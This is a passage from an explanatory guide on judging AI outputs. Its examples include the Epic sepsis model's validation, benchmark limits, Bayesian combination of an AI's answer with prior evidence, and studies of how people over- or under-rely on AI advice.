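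Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one, in line with Epic's own figures for the new version. With the alert level set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were right, compared with 7% to 14% of the old version's. The new version is better, but most of its alerts are still false. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version and more than 100 organisations still had the original, so a nurse needs to know which one is running.

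The newer test also has a proxy problem. Its definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, counts patients as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody treated are counted as not having it, so the test can't measure how often the model detects cases that clinicians miss entirely.

The choice of definition also changes the score, so a salesperson could truthfully quote different scores for the same model. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version on 198,494 visits within the Mass General Brigham hospital group and scored it against three common definitions. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (5,832 cases), 0.94 under the definition used for hospital quality reporting (2,366 cases), and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance (3,881 cases).

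### Whether anyone has tested it on cases like these

External validity is whether a result from one set of cases holds for others. In tests outside the company, the first Epic model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Staff at those hospitals might particularly want an alarm.

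An overall figure can also be high partly because it includes many easy cases. In the Mass General Brigham test, 68% of visits were by people whom the emergency department sent home. Very few of them had sepsis, and the model could usually rank them low. Among admitted patients, the AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. The lower figure is the relevant one for a nurse on a ward that takes those patients.

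Alert thresholds don't transfer between hospitals either. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan would have had to set the threshold at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. A nurse who moved between them and kept using the same threshold would badly misjudge patients' risk at one of the two.

A case can also differ from the test cases because someone gives the system a lower-quality input. Raji and colleagues cite documents showing that Las Vegas police used photographs classed as "non-suitable" in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year. Accuracy measured on clear photographs is a poor guide to accuracy in those searches.

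It helps to ask a supplier who tested the system, which version they tested, what kinds of case the test included and what counted as a correct result. Mass General Brigham went further by running the model for several months and storing its scores without showing them to clinicians. An individual can do something similar by writing down the next 50 outputs before acting on them and later recording how each case turned out. The record has to include cases the system did not flag, because without them it can't show how many real cases the system missed.

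### Rewording the case and asking elsewhere

Repeating a question in the same words shows only part of how much a model's answers can vary. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) asked each of four language models about 400 questions in seven equivalent wordings, with five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, it was more common for one answer to be right and another wrong when the wording changed than when it stayed the same. For one small model, Qwen-3 8B, this happened in 6.6% of pairs of answers to the same wording and 17.2% of pairs to different wordings.

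A good rewording of a question keeps its meaning. *perturber* (2026), a tool for testing language models, offers several ways to reword text, including different vocabulary, plainer language, a more formal or casual register, and translation into another language and back. A user can try two of these by hand. If the answer changes, at least one answer is wrong or the question is ambiguous.

If the answer doesn't change, the user has learned much less. The one exception among the 12 combinations was a model that got only about 1% of the questions right, so its correctness hardly varied. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found that when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 predicted whether learners would get individual steps of a problem right, its predictions were highly consistent but had poor validity. Predictions from repeated runs correlated at about 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement.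 Their correlation with what the learners did was 0.03, and 0.10 when the model had more context. The predictions were also too optimistic on average, by 33 percentage points with little context and 47 with more.

Agreement with another source is better evidence, provided the source is independent. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between two unvalidated measures gives a false sense of security. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of any other tool that uses arrests as a proxy for crime, because both share that flaw.

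Chatbots can share weaknesses too. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models perceive images, found that all the models failed the same 61.8% of the counting questions. Their wrong answers may have differed, so asking a second model may still expose an error. But when two models agree on how many people are in a photograph, counting the people is a much better check than relying on that agreement. A second source is more independent the more its data and method differ from those of the first, as with a blood test done after a sepsis alarm.

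### Why a well-written answer seems right

Written answers rarely come with error rates, so people judge them partly by how they are written. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, measured how much this misleads people. Participants read answers from three language models and estimated the chance each answer was right. The researchers compared those estimates with whether the answers were correct and with the models' internal confidence, which is the probability a model assigns to its own answer.

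Participants overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations increased their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. The models' internal confidence was also a better guide to which answers were right than participants' judgments were, so the explanations had left out useful information about the answers' reliability.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the explanations sounded. They selected the judgements people had made when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that doubtful answers sounded doubtful. In these judgements, people's confidence was more accurate for all three models. People were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones in all three parts of the experiment. The evidence for this second improvement was very strong in two parts, where the data were over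 100 times more likely if there was an improvement than if there was none. In the other part, they were 6.48 times more likely. People's confidence generally remained less accurate than the models' own. Because the researchers selected the judgements after collecting them, they did not test how people respond to a chatbot that always words its answers this way.

A model's stated confidence can be informative if the developer has tied it to the model's internal confidence. A reader who doesn't know whether the developer has done this should treat phrases like "certainly" and "it is well established that" as matters of style.

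Fluency misleads for a related reason. People who know little about a subject often write about it vaguely or awkwardly, so polished writing is some evidence that a person knows the subject, but it isn't evidence that a language model does. Good sentences can also hide problems in the document as a whole. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its machine translation from Chinese to English was as accurate as human translation. Raji and colleagues note that outside researchers found it fell short when they judged whole documents or compared it with expert translators.

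### Checking a written answer claim by claim

Suppose a hospital manager asks a chatbot about the sepsis model and receives this invented answer, with a link to the 2021 study:

A 2021 study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the Epic Sepsis Model missed 67% of patients with sepsis. It raised alerts in 18% of stays, and about one alert in eight was correct. The study covered one health system, so the miss rate may differ at other hospitals or with later versions of the model.

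1. Break the text into claims, each of which could be true or false by itself. Here there are five: the study and its size, the 67%, the 18%, the one alert in five, and the prediction about hospitals today. If time is short, the manager should start with the claims on which the decision rests.
2. Open the cited source. It exists, it dates from 2021 and it covers 38,455 stays. A claim without a source remains unchecked until the manager finds one.
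3. Check that the source supports the claim, reading the surrounding text as well as the matching sentence, because people tend to stop at the first words that agree. The study supports the 67% and the 18%. It does not support the prediction, because it tested the first version of the model in one hospital system.
4. Redo the calculation. The study reports 6,971 alerts and 1,709 missed cases out of 2,552, which leaves 843 correct alerts. That makes 12%, or about one alert in eight. The chatbot's answer confused the share of patients who triggered an alert with the share of alerts that were correct.
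5. Ask again in a fresh session, in different words and without pasting in the first answer, so that the earlier conversation can't steer the reply. Asking what has changed since 2021 might bring up the second version.

Three of the five claims survive, but the two that failed are the ones a manager would act on.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the text into claims | A false claim sitting among true ones | Something important that the answer left out |
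| Opening the source | An invented source, or the wrong one | An error in a real source |
| Checking support | A misreported finding, or a conclusion that goes too far | Better or newer evidence elsewhere |
| Redoing the calculation | Wrong arithmetic, or a percentage of the wrong group | Wrong figures going into the sum |
| Asking in a fresh session | An unstable answer, and sometimes an omission | An error that the model makes every time |

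A non-expert can do all five checks, but may not recognise a poor source or notice an omission. When the decision is serious, someone who knows the subject should look at the list of claims, which takes much less time than researching the question from scratch.

### Why a benchmark score may not carry over

Developers often support claims about a language model with its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Like any measuring instrument, a benchmark needs to be checked for construct validity, which is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. A high score on an intelligence benchmark may be irrelevant or misleading if the questions have little to do with intelligence. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean and colleagues, reviewed 445 articles from leading machine learning conferences to see how researchers establish the construct validity of benchmarks. It calls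 for better practice and offers developers a checklist. The simplest precaution for users is to read some of the questions and judge how closely they resemble the task they have in mind.

A benchmark score also depends on the testing conditions. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts an AI system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with special software around the model and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the special set-up let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, while the standard one removed it after every move. Both scores are correct, but the higher one is the better guide to a product only if that product keeps the model's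 reasoning in the same way.

A model with a high average score can still be weak at a particular skill. On *HumanSightBench*, counting accuracy stayed low, ranging from 4.6% to 27.5%, even as overall scores rose from one model to the next. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of the 21 skills tested, but other models beat it at some skills, including recognising colours. A warehouse manager who wants an AI to count boxes in photographs should look for the counting score.

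Many benchmarks also give credit for getting a question right once, but people at work need the answer to be right every time. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces a benchmark of 544 elementary questions about text and images, which tests whether a model answers them, and slight variations of them, correctly every time. In one example, the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Google reports that leading models improved significantly on the exam in the six months before its launch.

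Even rare errors add up over repeated use. If errors fall at random, a model that is right 97% of the time has an 86% chance of getting five answers in a row right (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.86). Over 20 answers, the chance falls to 54%. If someone uses the model to fill in forms with 20 fields each, nearly half the forms will probably contain at least one error.

The most relevant benchmark is a sample of one's own work with known answers, including some awkward cases and some reworded ones. A small sample can reveal a serious problem quickly, but it can't establish that errors are rare. If an AI gets all 20 test cases right, its true error rate could be as high as 14%, using the usual 95% margin. With 100 cases and no errors, that upper limit falls to about 3%.

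## Combining the AI's answer with other evidence and deciding whether to accept it

Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company suspects that a customer forged a repair invoice. The handler puts the chance of forgery at 30%, based on the customer's history and the look of the invoice. An AI system then classifies the invoice as forged. In tests, the system correctly classified 80% of forged invoices and 80% of genuine ones. If those rates also hold for cases like this one, the chance that the invoice is forged is now about 63%. It is lower than 80% because the handler's initial estimate was only 30%.

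That would be correct only if the chance of forgery had been 50% to begin with. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues argue in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* that this mistake may explain many cases of over-reliance. People treat the system's reliability as the probability that its current answer is right, which is a form of base rate neglect.

Counting cases gives the right figure. By the handler's estimate, 30 of every 100 invoices that look as suspicious as this one are forged and 70 are genuine. The AI answers yes for 24 of the forged ones (80%) and 14 of the genuine ones (20%), so 24 of its 38 yes answers are right, or 63%. In odds, the handler starts at 3 to 7, and the AI's yes multiplies that by 80 ÷ 20 = 4, giving 12 to 7. This is Bayes' theorem again, with the handler's own estimate in place of the base rate. The same answer would raise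 a starting estimate of 10% to only 31%, and one of 70% to 90%. A no would have lowered the handler's 30% to about 10%.

Warning people that the AI makes mistakes may not be enough to correct the error. Mikhaylova and colleagues cite psychological research in which people who learned that their evidence was weak became less confident in their prediction but did not move it towards the base rate. A handler who hears that the AI is often wrong might therefore still conclude "forged", but with less confidence.

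The AI's 80% accuracy is also a poor guide to how often to accept its answers, although a widely used rule is to follow an AI about as often as it is right. Someone who accepted a random 80% of its yes/no answers and reversed the rest would be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% for someone who accepted them all.

Mikhaylova and colleagues propose an interface that asks for the user's own answer and its probability, shows the AI's answer with its sensitivity and false-positive rate, and then calculates the combined probability. A slider shows how much the result depends on the starting estimate. The interface was a prototype, and they did not test whether it improves decisions. In a follow-up, *Supporting Bayesian Reasoning to Mitigate Over-Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2026), the group reanalysed data from an experiment on forensic decisions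 and found that the bias may vary from case to case rather than being a fixed habit of certain people. They also suggest that making an AI more accurate could worsen over-reliance.

### When the AI has seen the same evidence

Multiplying the odds by four assumes the AI's answer is independent of what the handler already knew. Suppose the handler became suspicious because the invoice mixes two typefaces, and the AI examined the same invoice. Some honest builders send invoices with mixed typefaces, and an AI that reacts to the typefaces will wrongly flag many of those invoices. The table shows what could happen with 100 mixed-typeface invoices, 30 of them forged.

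| What the AI reacts to | Yes to the 30 forged | Yes to the 70 genuine | Chance of forgery after a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only things the handler has not considered | 24 | 14 | 63% |
| Partly the typefaces | 27 | 42 | 39% |
| Only the typefaces | 30 | 70 | 30% |

All three systems could be right 80% of the time across invoices in general. But when an invoice has mixed typefaces, a yes from the second system multiplies the odds of forgery by only 1.5, and a yes from the third adds nothing because it repeats what the handler had already noticed. Treating that yes as new evidence would count the typefaces twice. A no from the second system would lower the chance of forgery to about 10%, because that system usually flags invoices of this kind.

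The handler is unlikely to have figures like these, but can separate the evidence the AI had from the evidence it lacked. If the AI saw only the invoice, the handler can first estimate the chance of forgery from the customer's history and the general rate of forgery, then adjust that estimate using the AI's answer as the only evidence from the invoice. The first estimate leaves out the typefaces because the AI has already seen them. This works best when the AI's error rates were measured on similar customers. It fails if the handler has typed "I think this is forged" into the question, because the answer may then partly reflect the handler's suspicion.

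### Measuring the error rate on your own tasks

If the 80% figure comes from a supplier's test, that test may have used quite different invoices. The handler can measure the rate on their own invoices by taking a random sample of the AI's past answers, finding the correct answers without using the AI, and counting how many match. The sample should be random because checking only the answers that looked odd would make the AI seem worse than it is. It also helps to decide beforehand what counts as an error, including whether an incomplete answer does.

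A more precise estimate of the AI's accuracy requires checking more answers. The table shows the usual 95% range for the AI's true accuracy if it gets 80% of the checked answers right, calculated with a standard formula called the Wilson interval. The last column repeats the invoice calculation for both ends of that range, assuming that the AI's answer is independent evidence and that the AI is equally accurate on forged and genuine invoices.

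| Answers checked | Right | Range for true accuracy | Chance that the invoice is forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% | 38% to 83% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% | 46% to 77% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% | 55% to 71% |

Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many checks. The uncertainty also depends on how many forged invoices the sample contains. If 10% of all invoices are forged, a random sample of 200 will contain only about 20 forgeries, so the estimate of how many forgeries the AI catches will be as uncertain as the one in the first row of the table. The handler can improve this estimate by adding past invoices that investigators proved to be forged, as long as the two groups are counted separately.

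### Error rates differ between products and over time

An average error rate for AI chatbots can't replace a check of the particular chatbot being used, because error rates can differ widely between chatbots. In October 2026, before the American midterm elections, researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven chatbots. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. But the error rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. A voter who used Claude and relied on the overall average would have expected fewer than half as many errors as the test found. In one case, Claude gave deadlines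 for registering to vote in Michigan that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some of its key safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used an interface for software developers. The nonprofit said it had compared answers from that interface with answers from Claude's website and found them similar. That weakens the objection, although the comparison was internal. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions and was still testing them, so the rate for Copilot may already be out of date.

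A chatbot's measured error rate can depend as much on what counts as an error as on which chatbot is tested. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found fault with 29% of chatbot responses to general voting questions in English, but only 12% were inaccurate or outdated. The rest of the faulty responses were incomplete or unclear. GPT-5.5 gave accurate, specific and complete information 89% of the time, and Muse Spark 61%. States United's *AI and Elections* describes another retest, covering Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. According to CyberScoop, the error rates of two models had dropped to zero in that retest, but ChatGPT's lists of candidates in current primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. The report also found that chatbots directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

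Products also change during a test. On 20 October, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now drew on voting information compiled with state and local election officials. Error rates measured earlier that month may not apply to the later version. Anyone keeping a local record should note the product, version and date, and start a new count after a major change.

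### Setting the acceptance threshold

Whether 63% is high enough depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Suppose that wrongly accepting the AI's answer, and so accusing an honest customer, costs £4,000 in complaints and lost business. Wrongly rejecting it, and so paying a forged invoice, costs £1,000. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected costs are:

Accepting = (1 − p) × £4,000

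Rejecting = p × £1,000

Accepting is cheaper when p × £1,000 is greater than (1 − p) × £4,000, which means that p must be above 4,000 ÷ (4,000 + 1,000), or 80%. In general:

Acceptance threshold = cost of wrongly accepting ÷ (cost of wrongly accepting + cost of wrongly rejecting)

Only the ratio of the costs matters, so the handler doesn't need exact amounts. Equal costs give a threshold of 50%, and a ratio of nine to one gives 90%. The handler should also count harm to other people, such as an innocent customer's distress, which an insurer's accounts would leave out.

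At 63%, accepting the answer has an expected cost of about £1,470 and rejecting it about £630. Rejecting is better, but a phone call to the builder would probably settle the question for a few pounds. Any conclusive check that costs less than £630 is worth making. A less certain check can also be enough. If a second, independent source is right 80% of the time and also indicates that the invoice is forged, the odds rise from 12:7 to 48:7, or 87%, which is above the threshold for accepting the answer. If it indicates that the invoice is genuine, the probability falls to 30%. A handler with no such check available can refer the case to a fraud investigator.

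The threshold also shows whether the handler needs more checks to estimate the local error rate. After 20 checks, the highest plausible figure for the invoice was 83%, which is above the threshold, so the handler couldn't yet tell whether to accept the AI's answer without other evidence. After 50 checks, it was 77%, which is below the threshold, so the handler knew not to accept the answer by itself.

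A low threshold can be just as reasonable. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) estimated from radiologists' decisions that the typical radiologist treated a false alarm as half as serious as a missed condition. At that ratio, treatment or follow-up is worth recommending once the chance that the condition is present exceeds one in three.

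### How radiologists and fact-checkers use an AI's estimate

That study mainly aimed to find out how well professionals combine an AI's estimate with their own. In it, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities for different conditions, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. Before starting, the radiologists read about the AI's accuracy and looked at 50 examples of its output. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

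The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's probabilities improved the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

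Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The first is that radiologists gave the AI too little weight. In the researchers' model, the correct weight is 1 for both the AI's evidence and one's own, but the radiologists gave the AI's evidence 0.26 and their own 0.88. With those weights, the claims handler would have gone from 30% to about 40% instead of 63%.

Underweighting alone would only have made the AI less helpful. The harm came from the radiologists' second mistake, which was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading when both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist thinks this patient is 60% likely to have it, and the AI's estimate is 30%. Because 30% is above the base rate, a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence will raise their own estimate. But the AI's estimate is based on the same image and is lower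 than the radiologist's, which would usually be a reason for the radiologist to go lower. In 22.5% of the assessments, treating the AI's prediction as independent would have moved the radiologist in the wrong direction.

Because of these mistakes, the researchers calculate that it would be best to leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. Even so, 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI, though neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones. A later analysis that the researchers cite found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy realistically.

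Amateurs also give too little weight to AI predictions, but apparently for a different reason. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 American adults to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the internet and saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that a statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 70% were true.

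People were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by always following the AI. They did better than the AI when its probability was near 50%. At exactly 50%, where following it would be no better than tossing a coin, they were right 62% of the time. They would have done better to follow the AI when its probability was below 33% or above 69%.

The main cause was participants' overconfidence in their own judgement. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI would have added only 0.1 points. They suggest that professionals may understand their own ability but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but overrate themselves.

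Participants also made less effort when the AI seemed sure, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%. The reduced effort made their own judgement only modestly worse, mostly on statements the AI rated as probably false.

A second round with new participants compared several ways of dividing the work:

| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide every case without the AI | 68.9% |
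| People decide every case and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI decides when it is confident, and people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when it is confident, and people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

Most of the benefit came from preventing people from overruling the AI when it was confident. In the remaining cases, seeing the AI's probability made almost no difference. These results depend on the researchers' adjustment of the probabilities, which required thousands of statements with known answers, so they may not hold for the confidence a chatbot states.

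### When people and AI together do worse than one of them

Studies of other tasks show a similar pattern. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, mostly on older systems that classify or predict instead of generating text. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. According to Recchia and colleagues, the losses came in decision tasks, while combinations showed gains in creating content. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI to start with, but adding a person usually lowered the AI's performance when the AI was better. Taken alone, the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

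Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their review for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI working alone. The results also varied widely between experiments, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the earlier finding seems to hold for generative AI.

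Experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task had better results than those without such a division. A claims handler might, for instance, contact the builder while the AI compares the invoice with earlier ones. The experiments also differed in other ways, so they can't show that dividing the task caused the better results. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), which analyses seven clinical datasets, gives a reason why separate tasks might help. A person and an AI can do better together than either would alone only if each corrects some of the other's mistakes, which is harder when they tend to make the same ones.

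Most of the experiments also gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people saw the AI's explanations but never learned the answers, the person and AI together did clearly worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people got both explanations and answers, the combination seemed to do better, by 0.30, but the uncertainty was large enough to include no benefit. No study had tested the effect of feedback directly. Still, these results are a further reason to record how outputs turn out, because the handler who checks 50 invoices may also learn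 which kinds the AI gets wrong.

### When to defer to the AI

Deferring means taking the AI's answer as one's own best answer, without adjusting it. A non-expert should usually defer when the AI has a better record than they do on similar cases, they know nothing relevant that it lacked, and they have no specific reason to think it is wrong in this case. A vague feeling that the answer is off does not count as a reason unless such feelings have proved right before. The radiologists did not meet the second condition, because the clinical history gave them useful information that the AI lacked.

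The case for deferring to AI gets stronger as AI improves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, on 5,000 of their statements. With web access, it was right 86.4% of the time. The researchers predicted from their earlier participants' behaviour that accuracy would fall to 83.0% if people saw the model's probability and made every decision themselves. They predicted it would rise slightly, to 86.7%, if people decided only the 13.9% of statements on which the model was least sure. No new participants worked with the model, though, and people might treat a stronger AI differently. The model's true accuracy may also be higher than its score. In 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers examined, the database's answer was wrong or the statement was ambiguous.

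Someone who defers to an AI on what is most likely true must still decide what to do. If the handler's AI were right 86% of the time, a yes from it would raise the chance of forgery from 30% to 72%. "Forged" would then be the best guess, but 72% is below the 80% needed to accuse the customer, so the handler should phone the builder or refer the case to an investigator. In a referral, it is better to withhold the AI's answer until the investigator has formed a view from the evidence, so that the answer doesn't influence that view.

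## Keeping prior beliefs from deciding the check

The claims handler suspected forgery before the AI system classified the invoice. A suspicion like that can determine the result of a check in three ways. The handler may accept the AI's answer because it matches the suspicion, or may look only for facts that support the answer. The handler may also mention the suspicion when asking a chatbot about the invoice, and the chatbot may repeat it as if it were an independent finding.

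### Accepting answers that match one's own

In experiments, professionals have favoured AI advice they already agreed with. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental-health professionals and psychology students advice from a mock AI system on assessing patients and deciding what care they needed. Participants were more inclined to trust and accept advice that matched their own first diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical when the advice differed from their judgement.

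Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, found the same preference among 124 Dutch police officers. A mock system advised the officers on fencing off the area of a crime, and they trusted and followed its advice more when it matched their professional intuition. Adding an explanation did not change their trust, so a good explanation may not be enough to get people to accept correct advice that conflicts with their intuition.

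*Stuck on Suggestions* followed an earlier attempt by the same group to measure the preference. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts estimated again, this time with an AI's estimate shown. For cases in which both of an expert's estimates were wrong by more than five percentage points, the researchers calculated how closely the second estimate followed the expert's first and the AI's, expressing each as a weight. A weight of 1 would mean that the second estimate moved point for point with that figure.

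| AI's figure compared with the expert's first estimate | Weight of first estimate | Weight of AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Within 15 percentage points | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| More than 15 points away | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The experts also rated their confidence higher when the AI's figure was close to their own (3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.24 otherwise).

The experts had a ten-second timer for half the images. The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen the preference for agreement, but the timer seemed to weaken it. Experts moved about 55% of the way to the AI's figure on average with the timer, compared with 49% without it. That looks more like automation bias, because the experts relied more on the AI in general.

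### When agreement is real evidence

Favouring advice that matches one's own view is not necessarily a bias. When two people work separately and reach the same answer, that answer is more likely to be right than either person's answer alone. Suppose the handler and an AI each classify 100 invoices and each get 80 right. The value of their agreement depends on how often they make the same mistakes:

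| | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Share right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 64 | 32 | 4 | 64 ÷ 68 = 94% |
| Mostly shared mistakes | 75 | 10 | 15 | 75 ÷ 90 = 83% |

Agreement should raise the handler's confidence by 14 percentage points in the first case but only three in the second. A handler who was 94% confident when most mistakes were shared would be giving agreement too much weight. The radiologists who treated the AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own made this kind of mistake.

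To separate bias from sound updating, researchers have to establish the right answers and measure how often right answers occur when the person and the AI agree and when they disagree. They can then test whether people's confidence exceeds what those figures justify. Giving people identical evidence and varying only whether it supports their view is less conclusive, because it can be sensible to doubt a source that contradicts something well established.

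The mental-health staff and police officers trusted advice more when it matched their own view, but either bias or sound updating would produce that result. Rosbach and colleagues first found that experts' final estimates stayed further from the AI's figure when their first estimates had been further from it. But someone who always moves 40% of the way towards advice would produce the same pattern, since a gap of 10 points would shrink to 6 and a gap of 50 to 30. The researchers therefore calculated separately how much weight experts gave to near and distant advice. The weights differed, which counts against this innocent explanation.

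The experts may still have been updating their estimates soundly, though. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made large errors on others, so experts had reason to give less weight to an AI estimate far from their own. The researchers also selected the two sets of cases by different rules. The AI had to be wrong in the set where it was close to the expert, with no such requirement for the other set. And when two estimates are nearly the same, it is hard to tell which one a person followed.

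A mistake is hard to catch when the person and the AI both make it, whether or not bias is the cause. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study by Rosenbacke in which doctors judged the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none changed a wrong diagnosis after the AI confirmed it, and such cases made up two-thirds of all the errors in the study.

### Searching for support after the AI has answered

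Recchia and colleagues tested whether lay people with plenty of time could catch an AI's mistakes. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each worked through 48 hard questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants first gave the probability that each was right. They revised these probabilities after reading an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, knowing that its answers were usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI and revised their probabilities again. Half the participants also received AI-written suggestions about what to research.

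GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants were right 73% of the time with its suggestions and 74% without them, a difference small enough to be chance. Someone who accepted every answer without checking would have been right 75% of the time and saved about 16 hours of research.

The participants' research helped somewhat, because they moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. But their average confidence in its wrong answers rose when they read them, and again after they did the research.

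A fair search shouldn't make people more confident in wrong answers on average, though it can mislead someone about a particular answer. Suppose a person gives each answer a 75% chance of being right, and research turns up a contradiction for 20% of wrong answers and, through misunderstandings, for 5% of right ones. Finding no contradiction should raise the person's confidence to 78%, and finding one should lower it to 43%. Confidence in the wrong answers should therefore average 71% after the search, down from 75%. The participants instead became more confident in wrong answers, which suggests that they read too much into what they found. This argument assumes that they trusted the AI about the right amount before they began, since people who trusted it too little would have had good reason to become more confident.

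Participants' written accounts suggest a common mistake, which was to become surer of an answer after finding nothing against it. One person, whose confidence in a wrong answer had risen, found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". A search in an unfamiliar subject often finds no contradiction even when the answer is wrong, so finding none is only weak evidence that the answer is right. If a search would expose 80% of wrong answers instead of 20%, finding nothing would justify raising confidence from 75% to 93%.

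The AI-written suggestions were meant to make the searches more revealing, but many were poor. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, subject experts judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Among the first 67 participants, those who received suggestions did slightly worse (72%) than those who did not (74%). The remaining 39 participants showed no such difference.

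Every participant saw the AI's answer before researching the question, so the experiment can't show how much better they would have done by researching first. The researchers also note that they tested only simple methods and questions with two options, and that expert judges might do better than lay ones. The experiment used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is much weaker than current models. Simply accepting a stronger model's answers would produce a higher score, and lay people might find its remaining mistakes even harder to spot.

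### Why questioning the AI can appear to work

Earlier research by Samuel Bowman and colleagues had seemed more encouraging. In 2022 they found that people who discussed hard questions with a language model did better than the model alone or people without it. They suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped.

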